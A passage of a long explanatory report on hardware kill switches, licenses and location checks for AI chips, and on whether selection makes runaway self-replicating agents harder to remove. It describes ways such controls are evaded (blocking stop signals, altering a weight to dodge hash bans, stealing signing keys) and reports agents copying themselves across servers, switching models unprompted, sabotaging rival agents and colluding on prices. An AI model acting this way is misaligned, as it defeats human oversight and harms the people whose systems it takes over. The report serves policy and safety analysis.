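The simplest kill switch is a remote command. An authority sends the chip a signed message, and the chip checks the signature and shuts down. This fails if the message doesn't reach the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches a chip, and so can block a stop signal. An agent that controls the machine's network settings could probably block it too.

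An authority could send a stop command to a single chip, but only if it already knows that the agent is running there. The command would work best on chips with cooperative owners, who would also stop the agent if asked.

### Licenses that expire

The alternative is a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how this could work:

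1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero and it can't compute anything.
2. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the number with a private key and sends back the result, which is the license.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip and adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
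5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip that it controls.

The random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old license. The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so taking the chip apart reveals nothing that would help someone forge a license. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since someone could carry the numbers and licenses back and forth on a storage device.

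Petrie would scatter thousands of these circuits across each chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat nearly all of the circuits without damaging the calculations around them. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of defeating each of 1,000 circuits, the chance of defeating them all would be about 0.004%.

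How long a license lasts determines how fast the switch works. Petrie suggests keeping licenses valid for days so that a network failure doesn't stop honest users. But if the number of agents doubles every three days, it grows by about a quarter during a one-day license and fivefold during a one-week license.

The larger problem is that the license covers the chip, whatever program is running on it. If an agent hijacks a hospital's server, the hospital will keep renewing the license and the agent will keep running. An authority that finds out can refuse the next renewal, but this also stops the hospital's own work. An expiring license would be more useful against an owner who has vanished or refuses to help, particularly where the police won't help either.

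### Proving what a chip is running

Attestation means that a chip uses a private key stored inside it to sign a statement about its own state or work, which an outsider can then check. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out, a design they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The second processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work and combine the receipts into broader claims, such as how much computing went into training a model, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules by blocking work that broke them.

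Suppose a regulator used this to ban the exact version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that a rogue agent was running. The chip could recognize the weights by their hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. But the agent could evade the ban by changing just one of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, which would change the hash. The regulator could instead allow only models on an approved list, but that would block everyone who fine-tunes their own. Even then, a rogue agent's copy of an approved Kimi model would have the same hash as a law firm's copy.

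Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say a chip running a search for software vulnerabilities has no information about whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

It might be better to require a monitor, an automated system that checks a model's behavior. The same hardware could verify that the model runs only alongside the monitor, and the license could depend on that proof. If the monitor looked for signs such as attempts to copy the model onto strangers' machines, it might distinguish a rogue agent from a lawful user, which none of the other mechanisms can do. But it would also read every private user's work, even if the data never left the chip. OpenAI's experience also suggests that monitors miss some of what they look for.

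FlexHEG chips could also keep weights from becoming public. A developer could encrypt a model so that only approved chips could decrypt it. People around the world could use it privately on their own hardware, but an agent could not copy it to an ordinary PC. This would give users much of the independence of an open-weight model. It would not satisfy Jeremy Howard, who wants people to be able to study and modify the weights, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

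Some of the technology for a kill switch already exists. Nvidia's chips support confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and can attest to a machine's configuration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building on such features to create credible records of how a model was trained. There seems to be no public prototype of a chip with the thousands of switches Petrie describes.

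### Checking locations and limiting connections

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's private key and use it on a machine closer to the server.

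Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of these location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,250 square miles. The checks also don't show what a chip is doing, so they wouldn't flag an agent that rents a server in Singapore if the chip is supposed to be there. Still, a list of where large groups of chips are would help investigators look for the forty or so that run a copy of Kimi.

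The remaining mechanism limits how many chips can work together. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of others, and the whole group would have a slow connection to the outside. Petrie and colleagues suggest that groups too small to be very dangerous could run without a license. This would distinguish users by size but would not separate rogue agents from lawful users.

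It would also work less well on agents than on training new models. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data. A finished model needs to exchange much less if its layers are split between machines, as in Anthropic's experiment with TV boxes. Suppose Kimi runs on five servers of eight chips, and each server passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. At 50 tokens a second, that is one megabyte a second, which a good home internet connection can carry. A limit of eight chips per group would therefore stop Kimi only if each group's outside connection were too slow for many ordinary uses.

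### Tracking before switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia denied this in a blog post published in English and Chinese.

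NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues against adding such controls in the future. It calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of the switch could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

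Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, but its worry about a single point of failure is sound and applies to any system in which one authorizer signs every license. The Clipper comparison is weaker because Nvidia mainly objects to controls hidden from the chip's owner, whereas flexHEG's designers want to publish the whole design so that buyers and rival states can inspect it. A switch built only into data-center chips also would not affect the scanner, though it could still shut off a hospital's cloud services.

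Governments have so far concentrated on tracking chips. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The draft allows inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could do it.

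On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds (newer cloud companies specializing in AI) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will also apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers. Those rules may matter more for AI agents, which are more likely to rent chips than to smuggle them. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that a new compliance chief will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board.

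Three days later Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4 the act was not yet law, but its chances look good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

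The act would help the US learn where exported chips are, but it would not shut any of them down. It also would not cover an agent running on a server inside the US.

### How many chips a switch would miss

A kill switch built into new chips would not affect chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began work in January 2027, the changeover would therefore finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

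We can also estimate how much computing power the switch would miss in the meantime. Petrie cites an estimate that the stock of computing power from Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued, every new chip had the switch and owners kept all their old ones, the share without it after *m* months would be

2^(−m/10)

| Time since every new chip has had the switch | Share of computing power without it |
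|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% |
| 2 years | 19% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 2% |

The old chips' share falls quickly, but the chips still exist. Suppose ten million chips as powerful as an H100 were in use when the switch arrived (an invented figure). At forty chips per copy, they could run 250,000 copies of Kimi. Even if only 1% of the chips still worked years later, they could run 2,500 copies, and each copy could serve many agents.

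Manufacturers could shorten the wait by updating the firmware, the low-level code that operates a device, on chips that customers already own. The update might make those chips require licenses. Big cloud companies would probably install it if the law required it, but smugglers would not. Huang acknowledged to senators in December that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

Some hardware would remain uncovered however long anyone waited. Compare what different models need:

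| Model | What it runs on | Whether a switch in new data-center chips would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Small models of a few billion parameters | Gaming PCs, some phones, groups of TV boxes | No |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One data-center chip or a very good gaming card | Only on a new data-center chip, and not if small groups are exempt |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About forty H100s | Mostly, once old chips are gone |

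Petrie and colleagues say their system could govern only the most computing-intensive AI, and that restricting small-scale computing is "largely futile" because bad actors can always get some. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from Canada to India, would escape most versions of the switch.

Small models also improve faster than chips with a kill switch could spread. They trail the best AI by about a year or less, while the changeover would take at least 3.7 years. An agent that needs a rack of licensed chips when the changeover begins could probably run on an exempt desktop well before it ends. The switch might still give defenders an advantage by keeping runaway agents off the strongest models.

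An American kill switch also would not cover chips made in other countries. China makes its own AI chips and is very unlikely to add a switch controlled by Washington. One of the bills attached to the defense package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, which would give Chinese companies more reason to buy chips that an American switch could not disable.

### A pause that needs three signatures

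In 2025, Buterin proposed a worldwide pause designed so that no government would control it alone. Industrial AI hardware would include a small trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, each from a different major international body, at least one of which has no military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

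The same signatures would work on every device, so there would be no practical way to keep one company's or army's devices running while stopping the rest. The bodies could publish the signatures on a blockchain, where anyone could check that they were the same for every device. Buterin leaves out consumer hardware because he does not want kill switches in laptops. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the system to laptops.

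By the calculation above, a switch in every new chip could cut computing power by 90% after about two years and nine months, and by 99% after five and a half years. It would take longer if any country made chips without the switch.

All three bodies must sign to keep the chips running, so any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent this, but thieves would then need to steal two keys instead of three. The table uses two invented figures, a 0.1% chance that each body fails to sign in any given week and a 5% chance that thieves steal its key over the life of the chips. It treats all of these events as independent.

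| Signatures required | Bodies that must refuse to stop the chips | Chance of an accidental stop within a year | Chance that thieves can sign for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14% | 0.01% |

Two out of three looks like the better choice unless the bodies are very bad at guarding their keys. A short grace period would also prevent most accidental stops, but would delay deliberate ones.

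Buterin's switch would stop everyone, hospitals as well as runaway agents. This protects people from political targeting but makes the switch very disruptive to use, so the international bodies would probably hesitate until the damage was enormous. A pause also wouldn't delete the agents' files, and the agents could start again when the signatures resumed. Defenders would have to clean the machines holding those files during the pause, with most of their own AI switched off.

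A long pause would do more, because cutting computing power by 90% would make the remaining chips much more expensive to rent. An agent that earns $200 a week and pays $168 for its chip could not afford even a 20% increase. Agents on hijacked gaming PCs would not have to pay the higher price, though, and Buterin himself calls the pause a stopgap. He expects that whatever a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later.

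### Tampering and stolen keys

Chip designers worry a lot about physical attacks. Someone with the right equipment can briefly disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a signature, so that it accepts a forged one. Petrie and Aarne consider firmware licenses vulnerable to this, which is one reason Petrie wants thousands of separate circuits. An attacker could also cut and rewire circuits with an ion beam, but the features on advanced chips are too small for most such tools. If someone opens a flexHEG enclosure, the device could erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

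*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against well-resourced attackers and the privacy of chip owners as open problems. If Petrie's circuits share a design flaw, one attack might defeat all of them, so he proposes mixing several designs on each chip.

These attacks matter less for runaway agents than for smuggling, because an agent would need a human helper to physically tamper with the chips. But a helper could achieve a lot with a few chips. Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, since a secret project to build advanced AI would need that many. A method too slow and expensive to unlock 10,000 chips might be adequate for the forty needed to run Kimi, or the one needed to run Qwen.

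Stealing the signing key is a more realistic attack for an agent because it requires no physical access to the chips. OpenAI's agents have already obtained keys to other systems. A thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licenses. Petrie's chips have the matching public key built into their circuits, so it is hard to alter but can't be replaced after a theft. He would reduce the risk by using different signing keys for different batches of chips, storing those keys in specialized secure hardware and requiring several parties to sign.

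Destroying the keys could be worse, because if an attacker erased every copy, no chip could renew its license and all of them would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries. Each backup is another thing to steal, though a theft would be less dangerous if the thief also needed keys from other parties.

### Political abuse

An order like the one against Fable can't shut down a downloaded model, but requiring a license for chips would remove that protection. A government that controlled the licenses could stop a newspaper's copy of Kimi by refusing to renew the license for the newspaper's server. Even a system that only restricted where chips could be used would allow this, because whoever runs the trusted servers could ignore messages from a particular chip.

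Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest either requiring several major states to approve every rule or using the chips only to verify claims, not to block anything. The second option is safer for users but provides no kill switch.

Sharing control also requires rival states to stay in the agreement, and any state that makes its own chips can leave by producing some without the lock. A simple model by the same researchers suggests that an agreement could be stable if a cheating state had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning was not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. The figures roughly balance. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, and keeping the agreement is worth 1, then cheating is worth

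0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

A state that put the chance of catastrophe at only 5% would value cheating at about 1.07 and have a reason to leave. Governments' estimates of that risk differ by far more than five percentage points.

Petrie and colleagues describe one protection against abuse, a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. Even without a license, a chip could always run approved models or work in a small group of chips, and no authority could take this away. The newspaper could then keep using a modest model even if the government disliked its reporting, but a runaway agent small enough to qualify for the same exemption could also keep running.

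## Would natural selection make surviving agents more dangerous?

Defenders who can't stop every runaway agent will mostly stop the ones that are easiest to find. If the survivors pass on whatever helped them survive, the population becomes harder to remove, much as bacteria become resistant when doctors rely on a single antibiotic. Some researchers expect natural selection to make AI systems more selfish, and one argues that the ordinary market for AI is enough to start that selection.

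### What selection requires

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, new individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Things without DNA can meet these conditions, and Hendrycks's example is web browsers, which changed enormously within a few decades as developers copied successful features and people stopped using Internet Explorer.

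Natural selection can't act on a thousand exact copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro because they don't vary. Living cells occasionally make errors when they copy DNA, which creates new variants. But a computer can check a copied file against the original's hash and fetch it again if it doesn't match. Even if an error slipped through, one altered weight among 2.8 trillion would probably make no noticeable difference.

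Other parts of an agent do change, and a copy can inherit most of the changes:

| Part of the agent | How it changes | When a copy inherits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone, perhaps the agent, fine-tunes the model | If the agent copies its own version and doesn't download the original |
| Prompt | The agent edits its instructions | If it passes on the edited text |
| Memory files | The agent adds notes as it works | If it sends the files along |
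| Underlying model | The agent switches to another model | If the copy uses the new model too |

Fine-tuning a large model usually takes more hardware than running it, so runaway agents would probably differ mainly in their text, such as prompts and notes. The notes passed between generations in Anthropic's TV-box study showed that such differences can matter. But in the chain from Canada to India, each copy passed on the original prompt, so there was little variation for selection to act on.

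Some agents might outlast others because they hide better or spend less, but nobody has observed this in the wild, where there is no confirmed population of replicating agents. Even if agents met Lewontin's conditions, that would show only that selection occurs, not how strong it is or which traits it favors.

### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, is mostly concerned with AI that companies and governments use on purpose. His argument runs roughly as follows:

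1. Many organizations will run agents that differ, because each adapts them to its own work. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught.
2. Developers will base new agents on old ones, or imitate a rival's. This counts as inheritance even though no agent reproduces.
3. The agents that do best for their owners will spread. An agent that is willing to break the law has more options than one that isn't, so it will tend to do better.
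4. Real usefulness helps an agent spread, but so does merely seeming useful, being awkward to switch off, or gaining money and influence.
5. Competition will push owners to hand over more decisions and check fewer of them. Those who refuse will lose to those who don't.
6. AIs will eventually design their own successors, so quickly that the intentions of the original human designers stop mattering.

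Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones. Evolution often produces cooperation, but he expects AIs to cooperate with each other and leave people out. Some animals trade favors, as vampire bats do when they share blood with hungry members of their group, but people may have little to offer a much more capable AI in return. Animals also help their relatives, and AIs would be far more closely related to each other than to us.

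The argument depends heavily on the word "selfish". Hendrycks applies it to any behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this, and says an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people build smarter but less understandable AIs as selfish. This definition would also cover a pocket calculator that replaced a clerk. It is fairly easy to show that competition produces selfish AI in this sense, but much harder to show that it produces AI that fights for its own survival.

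In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models he could have used.

### Breeding and going feral

*The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, gives the fullest reply. It accepts that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but points out that dog breeding does too. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and got meek and obedient ones. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People at OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4, so GPT-5 did not come from models competing in the wild. Buyers and regulators mostly want AI that does as it is told.

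Hendrycks expects competition to reduce safety, but Boudry and Friederich note that it has helped make flying safer. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and that its designers understand it less well, but they answer that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is only mildly reassuring, because they add that some of the potatoes turned out poisonous.

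They also argue that design will outpace selection. Engineers improve AI in large leaps and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas natural selection works mostly through small changes passed from parent to offspring. A superintelligent AI would have even less reason to improve itself by trial and error. This is a good objection to the claim that natural selection would cause AI to become dangerous, but it doesn't make the AI less dangerous, because an agent that deliberately designs its successors to survive is more worrying than one that improves by chance.

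Bacteria pass genes to their neighbors as well as to their offspring, which is one of the main ways antibiotic resistance spreads. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* makes the same point about AI: if one system worked out how to escape human control, all the others could immediately learn how to do it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if agents "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision, competition among them could produce AI that seeks power and resists being switched off. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has said that AI systems don't need a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a related post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this remark and asks what would follow if the assumption were wrong.

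In the 2026 *PNAS* paper *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Software can evolve in the second way. In Tierra, a sealed-off simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites have evolved there, and so have parasites that live off other parasites.

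Müller and colleagues think open-weight models are already close to an ecosystem, because anyone can copy and modify them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their remark that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that it is still breeding, even when many people do it. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the dog breeds, and such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish in the same way.

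Boudry seems right about agents whose owners pay attention. People still decide what to do with Kimi, even though Moonshot can't decide for them. But this doesn't show that breeding is safe, as he and Friederich acknowledge in the case of AI weapons. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was persistent because OpenAI had trained it to be, not because of natural selection.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding cattle for milk did not make them harder to control, but that breeding AI for intelligence, as people do, might. Boudry answers that chess programs play far better than any grandmaster and remain perfectly easy to control. However, a chess program can't rent a server, as an AI agent might.

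Breeders can also miss a dangerous trait. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that people have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, which limits testing for rare failures. For example, if a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, a developer that tests it 10,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it.

An agent can go feral without changing if its owner stops paying attention. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs still wag their tails, and that an AI trained to be docile would probably also keep much of its training. That is plausible for an agent that someone loses by accident, but it is less reassuring when someone has fine-tuned the model first, which takes far less effort than undoing thousands of years of dog breeding.

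### How a rare variant takes over

A small model of the kind Cowen wanted shows what selection could do to feral agents. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and ten of them have a habit that makes them harder to remove, such as moving to a new host every night. Both variants grow at 0.2 a day. Defenders remove the ordinary copies at a rate of 0.25 a day and the others at 0.15. By the growth-and-removal rule, the numbers after *t* days are

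ordinary copies = 990 × e^(−0.05t)

harder-to-remove copies = 10 × e^(0.05t)

They are equal when e^(0.1t) = 99, which happens after about 46 days.

| Day | Ordinary copies | Harder to remove | Total | Average removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.249 |
| 30 | 221 | 45 | 266 | 0.233 |
| 46 | 99 | 100 | 199 | 0.200 |
| 60 | 49 | 201 | 250 | 0.170 |
| 92 | 10 | 995 | 1,005 | 0.151 |

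The defenders appear to be winning for more than six weeks, as the total number of agents falls by 80%. Then the total starts to rise, although the defenders are no less skilled than before. By day 92 there are as many agents as at the start, and nearly all of them are the kind that is harder to remove. The defenders would get an earlier warning by tracking how long a typical copy survives, because the average removal rate falls from the first day.

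If *p* is the share of copies that are harder to remove, it grows each day by about

0.1 × p × (1 − p)

The 0.1 is the difference between the two removal rates. At a share of 1%, the variant gains about a tenth of a percentage point a day, but at 50% it gains 2.5 points. If all the copies are alike, *p* is either 0 or 1 and the variant's share doesn't change, which is why exact copying matters.

The formulas also leave out luck. A single copy of the harder variant would have a 75% chance of dying out with all its descendants (0.15 ÷ 0.2), even though the variant grows on average. If the variant started with ten copies, the chance of all ten lines dying out would be about 6%.

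### Is partial shutdown worse than none?

Müller and colleagues warn that any containment that isn't fully effective will select for agents that can get around it, just as widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance. Boudry accepts this in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), noting that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

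Defenders still have reason to remove the copies they can. In the example, partial removal raised the harder variant's share from 1% to 50%, but only 100 copies of it existed on day 46. If defenders had removed none, both variants would have multiplied about 9,800-fold by then, and there would be roughly 98,000 copies of the harder one. Partial removal therefore cut its numbers by 99.9%.

Partial removal can backfire when the agents compete for a limited number of machines. Suppose only 100,000 machines are usable, and growth slows to nothing as they fill up. Without any removal, the agents fill all of them, and 1,000 of the copies are the harder kind. With the removal rates from the example, the ordinary copies die out and the harder ones spread until their growth has slowed to their removal rate:

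0.2 × (1 − N ÷ 100,000) = 0.15

This gives N = 25,000. The defenders have cut the total by three quarters, but there are now 25 times as many copies that they struggle to remove. Doctors face the same problem when a drug kills the ordinary bacteria that were crowding out the resistant ones. By this calculation, partial removal does more harm than good only if each harder-to-remove copy does more than about four times the damage of an ordinary one.

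Natural selection might not make surviving agents more destructive. It favors whatever helps an agent spread, and conspicuous harm often makes spreading harder. An agent that empties bank accounts attracts investigators, while one that quietly uses spare computing power may run for years. Boudry notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But some behaviors that would help an agent survive, such as stealing passwords or disabling security software, are themselves harmful. Selection would quite reliably make surviving agents harder to stop, but it might make them more or less destructive.

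Faster removal also helps defenders by leaving fewer chances for a copy to acquire the habit that lowers its removal rate to 0.15 a day. Suppose all 1,000 copies start out identical, and one in every 1,000 new copies acquires this habit by chance. If defenders remove ordinary copies at 0.25 a day, these produce about 4,000 more copies before they die out. On average, four of those have the habit, and each has a 25% chance of founding a lasting line, so the population has about a 63% chance of recovering. If defenders remove ordinary copies at 0.5 a day, only about 670 new copies appear and the chance of recovery falls to 15%.

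Doctors also slow resistance by combining drugs, as they do for tuberculosis, because a germ that resists one drug seldom resists all of them. If 1% of agents could evade each of two unrelated methods of stopping them, only about one in 10,000 could evade both. Defenders who use the methods one after the other lose much of this advantage, because the survivors of the first have time to multiply. CrowdStrike and its partners cut all four of Glassworm's channels at once for a similar reason.

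Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, and thinks the most plausible result is a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus companies, with well-behaved AIs hunting down the harmful ones. Decades of malware without a true catastrophe are decent evidence for this, but a capable agent, unlike a conventional virus, could rewrite itself.

### Personalities that spread as text

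An agent may not need its own copy of a model to replicate. Some AI safety writers worry about self-replicating personalities, pieces of text that lead a model to adopt a certain character and get the text copied elsewhere. The character might persuade users to post its prompt online, for example, or start a new agent with it. The text is only a few kilobytes, so it can spread far more easily than a model of thousands of gigabytes.

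Text also meets Lewontin's conditions better than weights do, because models rarely repeat a long text exactly unless they copy the file. But too much variation can make a line of texts die out. Suppose each text produces an average of 1.3 copies before it disappears. If 30% of the copies lose the passage that gets them copied, each original leaves 0.91 working copies and the line dies out. If only 10% lose it, each original leaves 1.17 and the line grows.

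A developer can still block a personality that runs on its closed models by searching for the personality's text and refusing to continue the conversation. A personality that can move between several companies' services is harder to stop, and if it can fall back on an open-weight model, no developer can cut it off. For now, closed models are better at long tasks, so a personality that switched to an open-weight model would probably become less capable. Researchers have done little work on how well such personalities could hide, or how often a changed version works as well as the original.

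### Agents that switch models and fight each other

In September 2026 the security firm Irregular described agents that switched to a different underlying model without a human telling them to. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that this is called "agentic self-modification". Switching models creates variation among agents without human direction, and the variation is large because a new model changes nearly everything an agent can do. For natural selection to occur, the agents that switched would also have to last longer or leave more copies than the others. That could happen if a developer blocked the agents' accounts and only those that moved to an open-weight model kept running.

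Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) shows how agents can come into conflict. In one experiment, three agents running the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were sabotaging them and fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as a rival's work. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, though some of the Mythos agents locked their rivals out before making peace. In one run, Opus 4.8 apologized for having "behaved badly with the cloaked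 daemon."

Conflicting instructions were enough to start the fight. It wasn't evolution, because the three agents had identical weights and the winners didn't produce any offspring. Still, the study shows that agents can already do some of what selection would reward, such as shutting out competitors and hiding from programs that hunt them. If feral agents competed for the same servers, those that did these things well might take over. But the high truce rate for Mythos 5 suggests that a developer can produce a model that usually makes peace, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view of breeding.

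The same study found that agents running the same model behave very similarly. In one experiment, 18 out of 30 agents independently named their copy of a project "mvp-game-loop". Selection is slow when agents vary little, and a trap that catches one copy will probably catch many. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

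### Whose competition is to blame?

Central oversight could reduce the number of agents that go feral, giving hardy lineages fewer chances to start. Müller and colleagues call for immediate regulation, because the possible damage is irreversible and nobody knows how much time is left. Boudry thinks the danger is further off but agrees that self-replicating agents should probably be banned.

Hendrycks's argument is at least as much a criticism of the closed developers. He warns that economic and international competition could be "the crucible that gives rise to selfish AIs", and urges companies and countries to cooperate to end that competition. A ban on open weights would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing as hard as before. It might even strengthen the pressure he describes, since their market would no longer have free alternatives.

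Boudry cites a more hopeful view, that competition has pushed companies to make their models better behaved, and that models now score higher on alignment tests. Hendrycks had already given a reason for caution with the example of Volkswagen, which built cars that recognized the US government's emissions tests. We would expect scores to rise if models were getting safer, but also if developers were selecting for models that are good at tests, so higher scores alone can't show that models are safer.

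Selection would continue even under a single regulator, which would have the most influence over which agents survived and spread. The result would depend on the regulator's goals. One that cared about safety could do a lot of good, but one that exempted its own military, as Buterin expects, would leave AI weapons to be selected for effectiveness.

One of Hendrycks's own proposals, the "AI Leviathan", is less centralized. It is a group of cooperating AIs that would band together against any AI that tried to seize power. He admits that it would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if the group turned on people. Anthropic's study gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. The researchers gave agents competing as sellers a private channel, and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. Even without the channel, they matched each other's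 prices to the penny.

Hendrycks would also avoid giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. This conflicts with Dean Ball's plan to let law-abiding agents without owners earn a living. Ball's plan would also select among agents, since those that break the law would lose their income. But it would work only if law-abiding agents outlasted criminal ones, and Ball expects crime to be more profitable.

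A narrower rule might satisfy most of these writers, but someone would have to define what it covers. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it has measurable thresholds. A rule against any model that can copy itself would soon cover most capable models, open or closed. A rule against running agents that make copies without a person's approval would leave people free to publish and use open-weight models, but enforcing it would depend on finding the agents that break it.

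## What shutdown and release laws can and cannot reach

Replacing today's chips with ones that need a license would take years, but a legislature can pass a law in a few weeks. The law could require developers to keep an off switch, to test each model before releasing it, or to keep its weights private. It could also put duties on whoever runs the model after release. A government can enforce these rules only against a person or company, which is easy to find before the weights are public and much harder to find afterward.

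### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large AI companies to keep a working off switch. Lieu introduced it on July 23, according to House records, within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

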